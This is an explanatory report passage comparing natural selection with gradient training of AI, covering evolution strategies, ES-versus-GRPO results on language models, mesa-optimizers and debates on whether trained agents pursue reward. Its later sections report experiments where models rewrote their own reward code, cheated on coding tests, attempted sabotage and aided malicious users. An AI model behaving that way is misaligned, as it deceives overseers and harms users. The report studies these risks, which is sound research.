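*Evolution strategies* apply selection to whole sets of parameters instead of single actions. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced them in the 1960s and 1970s. Their programs tested a batch of candidates, kept the best and mutated them to produce the next batch. The version that engineers now use on large neural networks repeats three steps:

1. Make N copies of the network and add random noise σε_i to the parameters of copy i, where each number in ε_i is standard normal.
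2. Run each copy and record its total score R_i.
3. Move the original parameters θ towards the better copies: θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ R_i ε_i.

This is a policy gradient in which the action is a complete set of parameters. Wierstra and colleagues derive it with the identity Williams used for REINFORCE. Suppose the coin-tossing forager, with w = 0, makes two copies with w = 0.5 and w = −0.5. Their average returns are 3.56 and 2.94 units. Dividing half the difference by σ = 0.5 gives an estimated slope of about 0.61, close to the true slope of 0.625. The program gets this estimate by running the copies, without differentiating anything.

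The method also follows from the replicator equation. If the equation acts on a population whose parameters are normally distributed around θ, the population's mean moves at the rate

σ × E[ε (R − R̄)],

which is the average update in step 3, apart from a constant. (R̄ acts as a baseline here, so it does not change the average.) The difference is in what happens next. Selection alone would narrow the population to the best types it already contains, whereas the program discards the copies and draws new ones with the same spread around the new mean.

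### Scoring by rank

One copy with an extreme score can dominate the update. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns that this can make the search settle too early or become numerically unstable. Wierstra and colleagues use *fitness shaping*, which replaces each score with a number that depends only on its rank in the population. Changing the scores without changing their order then has no effect. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI also used ranks in 2017, when they applied evolution strategies to deep networks.

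A simple version subtracts the average rank from each copy's rank and divides by the number of copies minus one. The table compares this with subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation.

| Score | Standardized score | Centred rank | Rule in *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.54 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.51 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.46 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
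| 100 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 1 |

Standardization limits the influence of the top score but makes the other four almost indistinguishable. Ranking spaces all five evenly. The rule in the last column ignores the lower half of the population. According to *Natural Gradient Ascent in Evolutionary Games* (2022), shaping can greatly speed up evolutionary dynamics, while replicator dynamics without it converge slowly but balance exploration and exploitation better.

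In a large population, a copy's rank is the proportion of copies with lower scores. The adaptive utility function of Robson, Whitehead and Robalino approaches the same form. But the economists derived their function from an agent's limits, while engineers adopted ranks to limit the effect of extreme scores and found that they worked well. Because of these different origins, the two don't share an equation in the full sense.

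Ranks can also mislead in the same way as Rayo and Becker's step function. In the earlier choice between a hunt (20 units one day in ten) and a bush (always 1.6), a copy that always hunts has a 90% chance of ranking below one that always chooses the bush if they are scored on a single day. If they are scored over 1,000 days, the hunter ranks higher about 98% of the time. Ranking therefore does less harm when less luck remains in each score.

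### When mutation and selection follow a gradient

A single individual can follow a gradient by trial and error, without averaging over many copies as evolution strategies do. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a program that adds a small random mutation to every parameter of one network. The program always keeps a mutation that does not increase the network's loss U, a measure of error. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the selection is.

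For very small mutations of standard deviation σ, the parameters move down the slope of the loss at a rate of βσ²/2, with added random noise. The average over many runs is ordinary gradient descent. If the program rejects every harmful mutation, the network still moves downhill on average, but its speed does not depend on how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues found in simulations with shallow and deep networks that the correspondence with gradient descent also holds approximately for mutations of finite size.

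Random drift can exceed progress along the gradient for many mutations. With one parameter, a slope of 1, σ = 0.01 and β = 10, the average movement per mutation is 0.0005, while the random movement is about 0.01. The accumulated progress equals the typical random drift only after about 400 mutations.

The result covers only the simplest kind of evolution. Whitelam and colleagues note that evolutionary schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent when networks in a population exchange information or when mutations change a network's structure.

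### Evolution strategies on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned whole language models with billions of parameters, a scale at which few researchers had expected evolution strategies to work. They used only 30 copies of the model per step, whereas Salimans and colleagues had used 10,000 or more on much smaller networks. Qiu and colleagues also standardized the copies' scores instead of ranking them. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO applies the same formula to the scores of the answers in a group. In that paper's test, standardized scores led to higher training rewards than raw scores.

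Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models they tested on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of evolution strategies but a different one of GRPO, and found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons. Two of the models appear in both papers:

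| Countdown accuracy | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

GRPO's accuracy differs between the papers by 42 points on one model and 23 on the other. Both differences are larger than the gap between GRPO and evolution strategies in either paper, so the results reflect how well each team ran GRPO as much as how well evolution strategies work.

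Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found evolution strategies slightly ahead on four tasks after 300 steps, but the two methods had changed the network very differently. In a separate run on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 steps each, evolution strategies moved the parameters about 90 to 110 times as far as GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues explain most of this distance as a random walk in directions that hardly affect the score. Their formula for its length is

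α√(dT/N),

where d is the number of parameters and T the number of steps. With their settings and about 4 billion parameters, this gives 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. Almost all the movement was therefore noise, although the small remainder was enough to learn the tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether this drift damages other abilities. Abdi and colleagues saw accuracy on an earlier task fall by about 10% during training on Countdown. In Hoy and colleagues' sequence of tasks, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO. Ba and colleagues found that evolution strategies generally preserved other abilities, and they attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on a small training set.

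Ba and colleagues also found that GRPO usually improved a model's single answers more, while evolution strategies made it more likely that at least one of 32 answers would be correct. For Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised average single-answer accuracy from 44.1% to 47.1% but lowered the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 from 78.6% to 77.0%. Evolution strategies raised both, to 45.9% and 80.4%. Ba and colleagues attribute this difference to the variety among the perturbed copies. The ordinary gradient's tendency to favour whichever good answer is already common could also contribute, but they did not test this.

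Newer work makes evolution strategies more efficient. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces EGGROLL, a method that builds each perturbation from two much smaller matrices. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) replaces EGGROLL's paired evaluations, which test each perturbation and its opposite, with a leave-one-out estimator that tests each direction once. With equal running time, the leave-one-out version did better in eleven of fourteen settings and was not significantly worse in any.

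### Competition between types is not envy

Subtracting the mean in the replicator equation describes competition between types. No individual has to know the mean or care about it, so the equation doesn't support the conclusion that selection produces individuals who judge their own outcomes relative to a mean.

Suppose a population contains equal shares of two inherited types of forager. One has a fixed happiness function and gathers 1.9 units on average, while the other compares itself with its neighbours and gathers 2. If fitness equals the harvest, the mean is 1.95, and the comparing type gains share at a rate of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If the harvests were swapped, the fixed type would gain share at the same rate. The equation subtracts the mean in both cases, so it doesn't explain why comparison would lead to a larger harvest. That explanation requires something like the limits on happiness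 in Rayo and Becker's model.

The equation doesn't guarantee that selection will produce good decision-makers. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) shows that the outcome depends on what offspring inherit. If they can inherit only a single fixed strategy, a strategy that is never the best reply to anything others do can survive. Agents that inherit the rule of choosing the best reply to the previous period's population may not drive out agents that inherit a dominated strategy, which does worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

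## How gradient training differs from selection across lifetimes

What offspring inherit matters even more when they learn during their lives. A genome builds a brain with its own reward system, which keeps training that brain for as long as the animal lives. By contrast, an engineer's program changes the policy directly, and the reward stays in the training code. Selection and the natural gradient may follow the same equation, but selection changes how common each inherited design for a learner is, while the gradient changes the probabilities of a single agent's actions.

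### What each process changes

Suppose the forager at the fork has learned to take the path 90% of the time, and the engineer then ends training and deploys it. Its policy is now a fixed number, w. If the orchard dies, the forager still takes the path on nine days out of ten and averages 0.2 units of food a day, although the bush would give it 2. The code that would compute a prediction error from the bare trees is no longer running. An animal would be disappointed on the first day and would soon change its habits.

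*Two notions of a goal* draws the same distinction. After a training cut-off, an agent only chooses actions, whereas people keep learning while they choose.

Baselines and habituation in reinforcement learning therefore resemble their evolved counterparts only while the agent is learning. GRPO compares a language model's rewards with a group average only during training, whereas people compare themselves with their neighbours throughout their lives. A policy trained with a novelty bonus may keep searching after training, but without a memory it is as likely to enter a room for the thousandth time as for the first. The discount factor has a more lasting effect, because a forager trained with a γ below 0.4 will go to the bush for as long as it is in use.

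### Which mistakes count

Selection depends on everything that happens in a life, including early mistakes. An engineer who trains an agent in a simulator often cares only about the final policy, which changes how much exploration is worth.

Suppose the forager, which gets 2 units a day from the bush, discovers an unfamiliar patch. With probability 0.1 the patch yields 3 units every day, and otherwise it yields nothing. One visit reveals which. On average, the forager loses 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 units on the day of the visit and gains 0.1 units on each day afterward, so the visit is worthwhile only if more than 17 days remain after it. An engineer who scores only the final policy would want the agent to visit every time.

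Suppose the visit also carries a 10% risk of death. A forager with n days left would lose 0.2n units on average through this risk and gain less than 0.1n, so the visit is never worthwhile. A simulated forager that dies starts again, but as Alex Turner (2022) points out in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an agent in the real world that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

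We should therefore expect natural curiosity to come with a fear of some unfamiliar things, which the bonus β/√N does not include. The Atari agents could keep jumping over a moving skull without lasting harm, but a habit that dangerous would soon kill an animal. The bonus size that works best in a video game is weak evidence of how curious selection should make any animal.

Scoring agents over whole lifetimes can also favour *more* exploration. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, discuss Norman and Clune's (2023) distinction between exploration that happens by coincidence and exploration that sacrifices reward in the present episode for information useful later. If the engineer scores each episode separately, this sacrifice only lowers the score. It can raise a lifetime score, as it did in the experiments where a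 learned reward led agents to try an object that was often bad.

### How much one life reveals

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) estimates how much a brain learns between two steps of selection. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection. That step depends on how many offspring survive, and this number gives almost no information about which of the parent's actions helped.

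The reward for a language model can be almost as uninformative, since a model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single 1 or 0 at the end. But the training program can calculate how the probability of every token depends on every weight, so it can adjust billions of weights in a coordinated way after one answer. Evolution strategies don't use this calculation, and in Hoy and colleagues' experiment, most of the distance they moved the weights was noise. When rewards arrive before the end, a critic can also assign credit to individual actions.

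This difference helps explain why evolved rewards exist. Robson argued that births are much rarer than meals, so an animal can learn more from the taste of food than from births. An engineer who can score every attempt has less need for a substitute reward, but that need returns when the task reward is rare, as in Montezuma's Revenge. In such cases, the engineer's problem is most similar to that of natural selection.

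### Who can revise the reward

Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), replaces natural selection with an imaginary designer called Ev, who wants people to have as many surviving descendants as possible. A hundred thousand years ago, she gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, including a liking for sweet food and an interest in new places. She tests her design in Africa, finds that it works, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are eating ice cream and exploring video game landscapes. Some take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them, and many use contraception.

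Engineers can rewrite a reward once they see how it affects behavior, and they usually check often. Researchers developed PopArt after seeing how clipped rewards changed play in Ms. Pac-Man, and others objected to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards and removed it. Natural selection is slower because it can't edit a drive directly. A drive disappears only as people who have it leave fewer descendants than people who don't.

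The persistence of a mechanism is therefore better evidence that it is useful now in reinforcement learning than in evolution. Engineers who still subtract a baseline probably still find it useful. People may still envy their neighbours because envy helped their ancestors, whether or not it helps anyone now.

Replacing a reward does not undo what a policy has already learned from it. Changing that requires retraining the policy, and to know whether retraining is necessary, the engineer needs to know what the policy learned to pursue.

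### What a trained policy pursues

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an *optimizer* if it searches among possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in but is not an optimizer, because its human designer did the optimizing. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer* and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*.

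Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, the goal a trained model learns to pursue, and it may differ from the reward. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A reward for reaching doors and a reward for reaching red things would have been identical in training. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might competently go to a red object instead of a door. The reward function cannot correct this, because it no longer affects the agent's actions after training.

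An agent may learn to pursue something that differs from both the designer's objective and its own reward, which adds a third objective to the two in the optimal reward problem. In people, fitness corresponds to the designer's objective, innate pleasures such as sweetness correspond to the reward, and what people come to care about, such as running a good bakery, corresponds to the learned objective.

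Turner argues that it is a mistake to expect trained agents to pursue reward. His argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which reward strengthens whatever led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens its tendency to act on that information. The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates, but it has never acted for the sake of the button, so it has no obvious motive to seize it.

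The update rule supports part of this argument. In the estimate g(a)R, the return R only affects the size and direction of the change to w. The forager's policy never receives R as an input, and a policy with one parameter is too simple to represent a desire for reward. A large network could represent one, so we can't tell from the update rule alone what such a network will learn.

Turner also argues that training selects for whatever accompanies reward, such as reaching a red door, just as strongly as it selects for getting a lot of reward. He notes that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy do not change his view, because they assume an agent that explores everything, whereas a real agent can avoid a rewarding action, as people do when they decline to try cocaine.

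In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that a policy with a sophisticated understanding of the world would do better by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. He argued that gradient descent should therefore favour reward-seeking over time, unless reward and task completion match perfectly in practice. He also thought the comparison with people was weak, because human brains do much besides search for a rewarding policy. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a broader objection from the writer Gwern, who maintains that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

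The replicator equation gives a rough estimate of the strength of Christiano's effect. Suppose a faulty grader lets an agent that aims for the grade collect 0.01 more reward per task than an agent that aims to do the work. If a policy initially aims for the grade with probability 0.001, that probability takes about 690 units of time to reach one-half, compared with 6.9 if the difference in reward were 1. If it starts at exactly zero, it never rises. A real network does not choose between two complete approaches, but the calculation shows that the dispute depends on how often the reward is wrong, how long training lasts, and whether the agent ever reasons about reward.

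The last condition is easier for a language model to meet than for a robot that starts with random weights. Language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning that is already there. Turner set pretrained models aside in 2022 but has since accepted that they weaken his case on this point.

### Experiments with exploitable rewards

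Experiments on this question have to distinguish exploiting a flaw in the reward from valuing reward for its own sake. A model that writes a program to print the expected test answers is exploiting a flaw, but this does not show that it values the reward itself. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward.

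*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, from simple ways of gaming an instruction to manipulation of the reward itself. By the end, some models rewrote the code that computed their own reward, but in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Cheating did spread to a new kind of task, but far too rarely to show a reliable preference for reward.

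In the second experiment, a group trained models on examples of low-stakes cheating. The models then cheated in new ways in new environments, and some also misbehaved in ways unrelated to the training examples. Because these models learned to cheat by imitation, the experiment shows how such behaviour can spread once a model has it, but not that reinforcement learning would produce it.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Because both versions earned reward by cheating, the reward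 alone cannot explain what they learned to pursue. This is better evidence for Turner's view that reward shapes a policy than for the view that the policy adopts reward as its goal.

Pure selection and gradient training can both favor outputs that exploit a flawed measure of success. The survey describes this problem in *best-of-n* sampling, in which a model writes n answers, a second model scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one without changing any weights. If n is large, the winning answer often exploits a quirk of the scorer. Combining several scorers, for example by averaging, substantially reduced this problem in both best-of-n sampling and PPO training.

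### Evolution as an analogy for training

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an example of how a learned objective can come apart from the one that produced it. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but people have their own objectives and may decide not to have children. The paper's footnote calls this only an evocative analogy and does not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Byrnes later proposed a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The two comparisons match the parts differently:

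| In nature | Evolution as training | Genome as code |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient training | Engineers, sometimes helped by an automated search over a few settings |
| The brain's reward system | An objective that the trained network may contain | The reward function in the training code |
| Learning during a lifetime | What the trained network does while in use | Training |
| An adult's knowledge and habits | What the network has worked out while in use | The trained policy |

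Byrnes argues for the right-hand column because people have invented nearly every successful learning algorithm themselves. An automated search works best for something that is complicated but takes little compute to run, such as a program that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles, so people can design them without such a search. They can also take weeks to run, so searching over them requires a lot of compute.

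Pope adds that each person learns from scratch. A child who grows up today and an ancestor who grew up on the savannah are two separate training runs, with roughly the same reward system but different experience. In Pope's view, the usual story about evolution is therefore wrong to treat humans as a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then deployed in a world of supermarkets.

On this account, a taste for ice cream illustrates a problem with the choice of reward, while the agent that goes to red objects illustrates a problem with what a policy learns from its reward. The child's learning worked as designed, and sweetness really is rewarding, but the relation between sweetness and fitness changed. The red-object agent received a reward that matched its designer's objective and still learned the wrong thing from it.

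Pope mainly argues against the *sharp left turn*, a predicted leap in the abilities of AI systems that the methods meant to keep them safe would not keep up with. He argues that human abilities leapt because culture began to preserve some of what each brain learned, when almost all of it had previously been lost at death. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Engineers do not run a billion learning steps on a model for every step of an outer search and then delete the model, so Pope sees no reason to expect a leap from the same cause.

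Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replies that evolution does not have to match AI training in every detail to be informative about it. He argues that if people had turned out to pursue genetic fitness consciously, everyone would have found that reassuring about AI, so the fact that they did not must be at least some evidence for concern. He is also not reassured by the idea that each person's upbringing is a separate training run. If people's values depend on the details of their upbringing, an AI system's values may depend just as heavily on the details of its training.

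Mowshowitz is right about the logic, but his argument doesn't settle how much weight the evidence deserves, and one example from a very different process deserves little. Byrnes takes a middle position. He agrees with Pope that evolution is too loose an analogy for detailed lessons, but he invented Ev to keep the lesson he thinks carries over, which is that someone who designs every innate drive can still be surprised by what a learner does with them after the world changes.

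For the devices in this report, comparing the genome to code usually fits better. Rayo and Becker's happiness function and an engineer's reward function both exist before learning begins, and both influence behaviour through what the agent chooses or learns. The replicator equation is the main exception, because there the report compares selection directly with the gradient.

### Learners inside a trained policy

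The strongest objection to this division comes from agents that learn without changing their weights. In 2016, Jane Wang and colleagues and, independently, Yan Duan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks on many related tasks. Typically, the network faced a new bandit in each episode and had to find the arm that gave the most reward. At every step, it received its previous action and the resulting reward as inputs. The researchers then fixed the weights and tested the network on new bandits. It tried the arms and settled on good ones, and its changing internal activity stored what it had learned.

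In meta-reinforcement learning, gradient training slowly shapes a learner, much as selection does across lifetimes, and the learner then adapts within each episode, as an animal does within its life. A forager trained this way could notice that an orchard had died and switch to a bush long after training had ended. Duan and colleagues also trained their agents on the total reward from several episodes of the same task, so early mistakes lowered the total, but the information the learner gained could raise its reward later. This brings the training objective closer to selection, which acts on results over a whole lifetime.

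Byrnes anticipated this kind of objection and replied that, as far as he knew, such *meta-learning* only tunes a few settings of an algorithm that people designed. That describes much of the field but does not fit these networks well. People wrote the outer algorithm, but training produced the rule the network uses to learn from one pull of an arm to the next. A better argument for separating the two processes is the difference in scale. Pope cites a popular meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer one, and later work that achieved about the same results with almost no inner loop. He estimates that in people, the inner loop takes over a billion steps for each step of selection.

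If training can do what selection does, it might also produce learners that judge outcomes against a reference point. The 2016 experiments did not test this, but a task where it would happen is easy to construct. Suppose one arm gives a reward of b and the other gives b + 1, where b is a new number between 0 and 100 in each episode. The network learns almost nothing about which arm is better from a first reward of 63. If the other arm then gives 62, the network should return to the first. The best policy compares each reward with the alternative and largely ignores its absolute size.

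Such a network would look like Rayo and Becker's forager, but for a different reason. The network compares payoffs because their absolute size is uninformative, even if it can register every payoff exactly. To test the economists' explanation, an experimenter would have to limit the range and precision of the rewards the network receives, and check whether tighter limits make it rely more on a reference point.

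The closest evidence so far comes from language models. William Hayes, Nicolas Yax and Stefano Palminteri reported in 2024 that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 made a mistake similar to the one people made with the 10-cent and €1 symbols. The prompt included a full record of past payoffs, yet the models tended to prefer options that had done well relative to their original alternatives, even when another option paid more. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked the models to estimate the payoffs first.

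The models show reference dependence with fixed weights, but this is poor evidence that training produced it to compensate for a limited ability to distinguish payoffs. The models could distinguish the payoffs well enough to avoid the mistake when prompted to do so. They may also have picked up reference dependence from the vast amounts of human writing they were trained on.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that selection may also operate within a single brain during its lifetime, which would make the division between selection across lifetimes and learning within one less sharp. The immune system works somewhat like this. It produces a great variety of antibodies, partly at random, and multiplies the cells whose antibodies fit an invader. In the theory of *Darwinian neurodynamics*, patterns of neural activity compete in a similar way. One group of neurons copies a pattern from another with small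 errors, and the patterns that solve a problem best spread furthest.

In a 2021 simulation by Dániel Czégel and colleagues, the competing patterns were solutions to a puzzle. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that they could also be reward functions. A brain could then search for useful rewards within one lifetime, as Sorg and colleagues' program does by gradient, rather than relying on better ones to evolve over generations. This would narrow the gap between how quickly engineers and nature can revise a reward.

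They also stress that selection requires only that an organism survive long enough to reproduce, and that it provides no error signal. This is a fair description of the algorithms they draw on, which keep any candidate that meets a minimum standard. It fits natural populations less well, because an animal with four surviving offspring contributes more to the next generation than one with two, and the replicator equation depends on that difference.

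Hamidi and Deacon call the proposed brain mechanisms hypothetical and say there is little research on how neurons might carry them out. Even if the mechanisms exist, something has to determine which patterns count as successful. Czégel and colleagues speculate that the brain's existing reward system does this. In that case, selection within the brain could produce new rewards, but the animal's inherited rewards would determine which of them succeeded.
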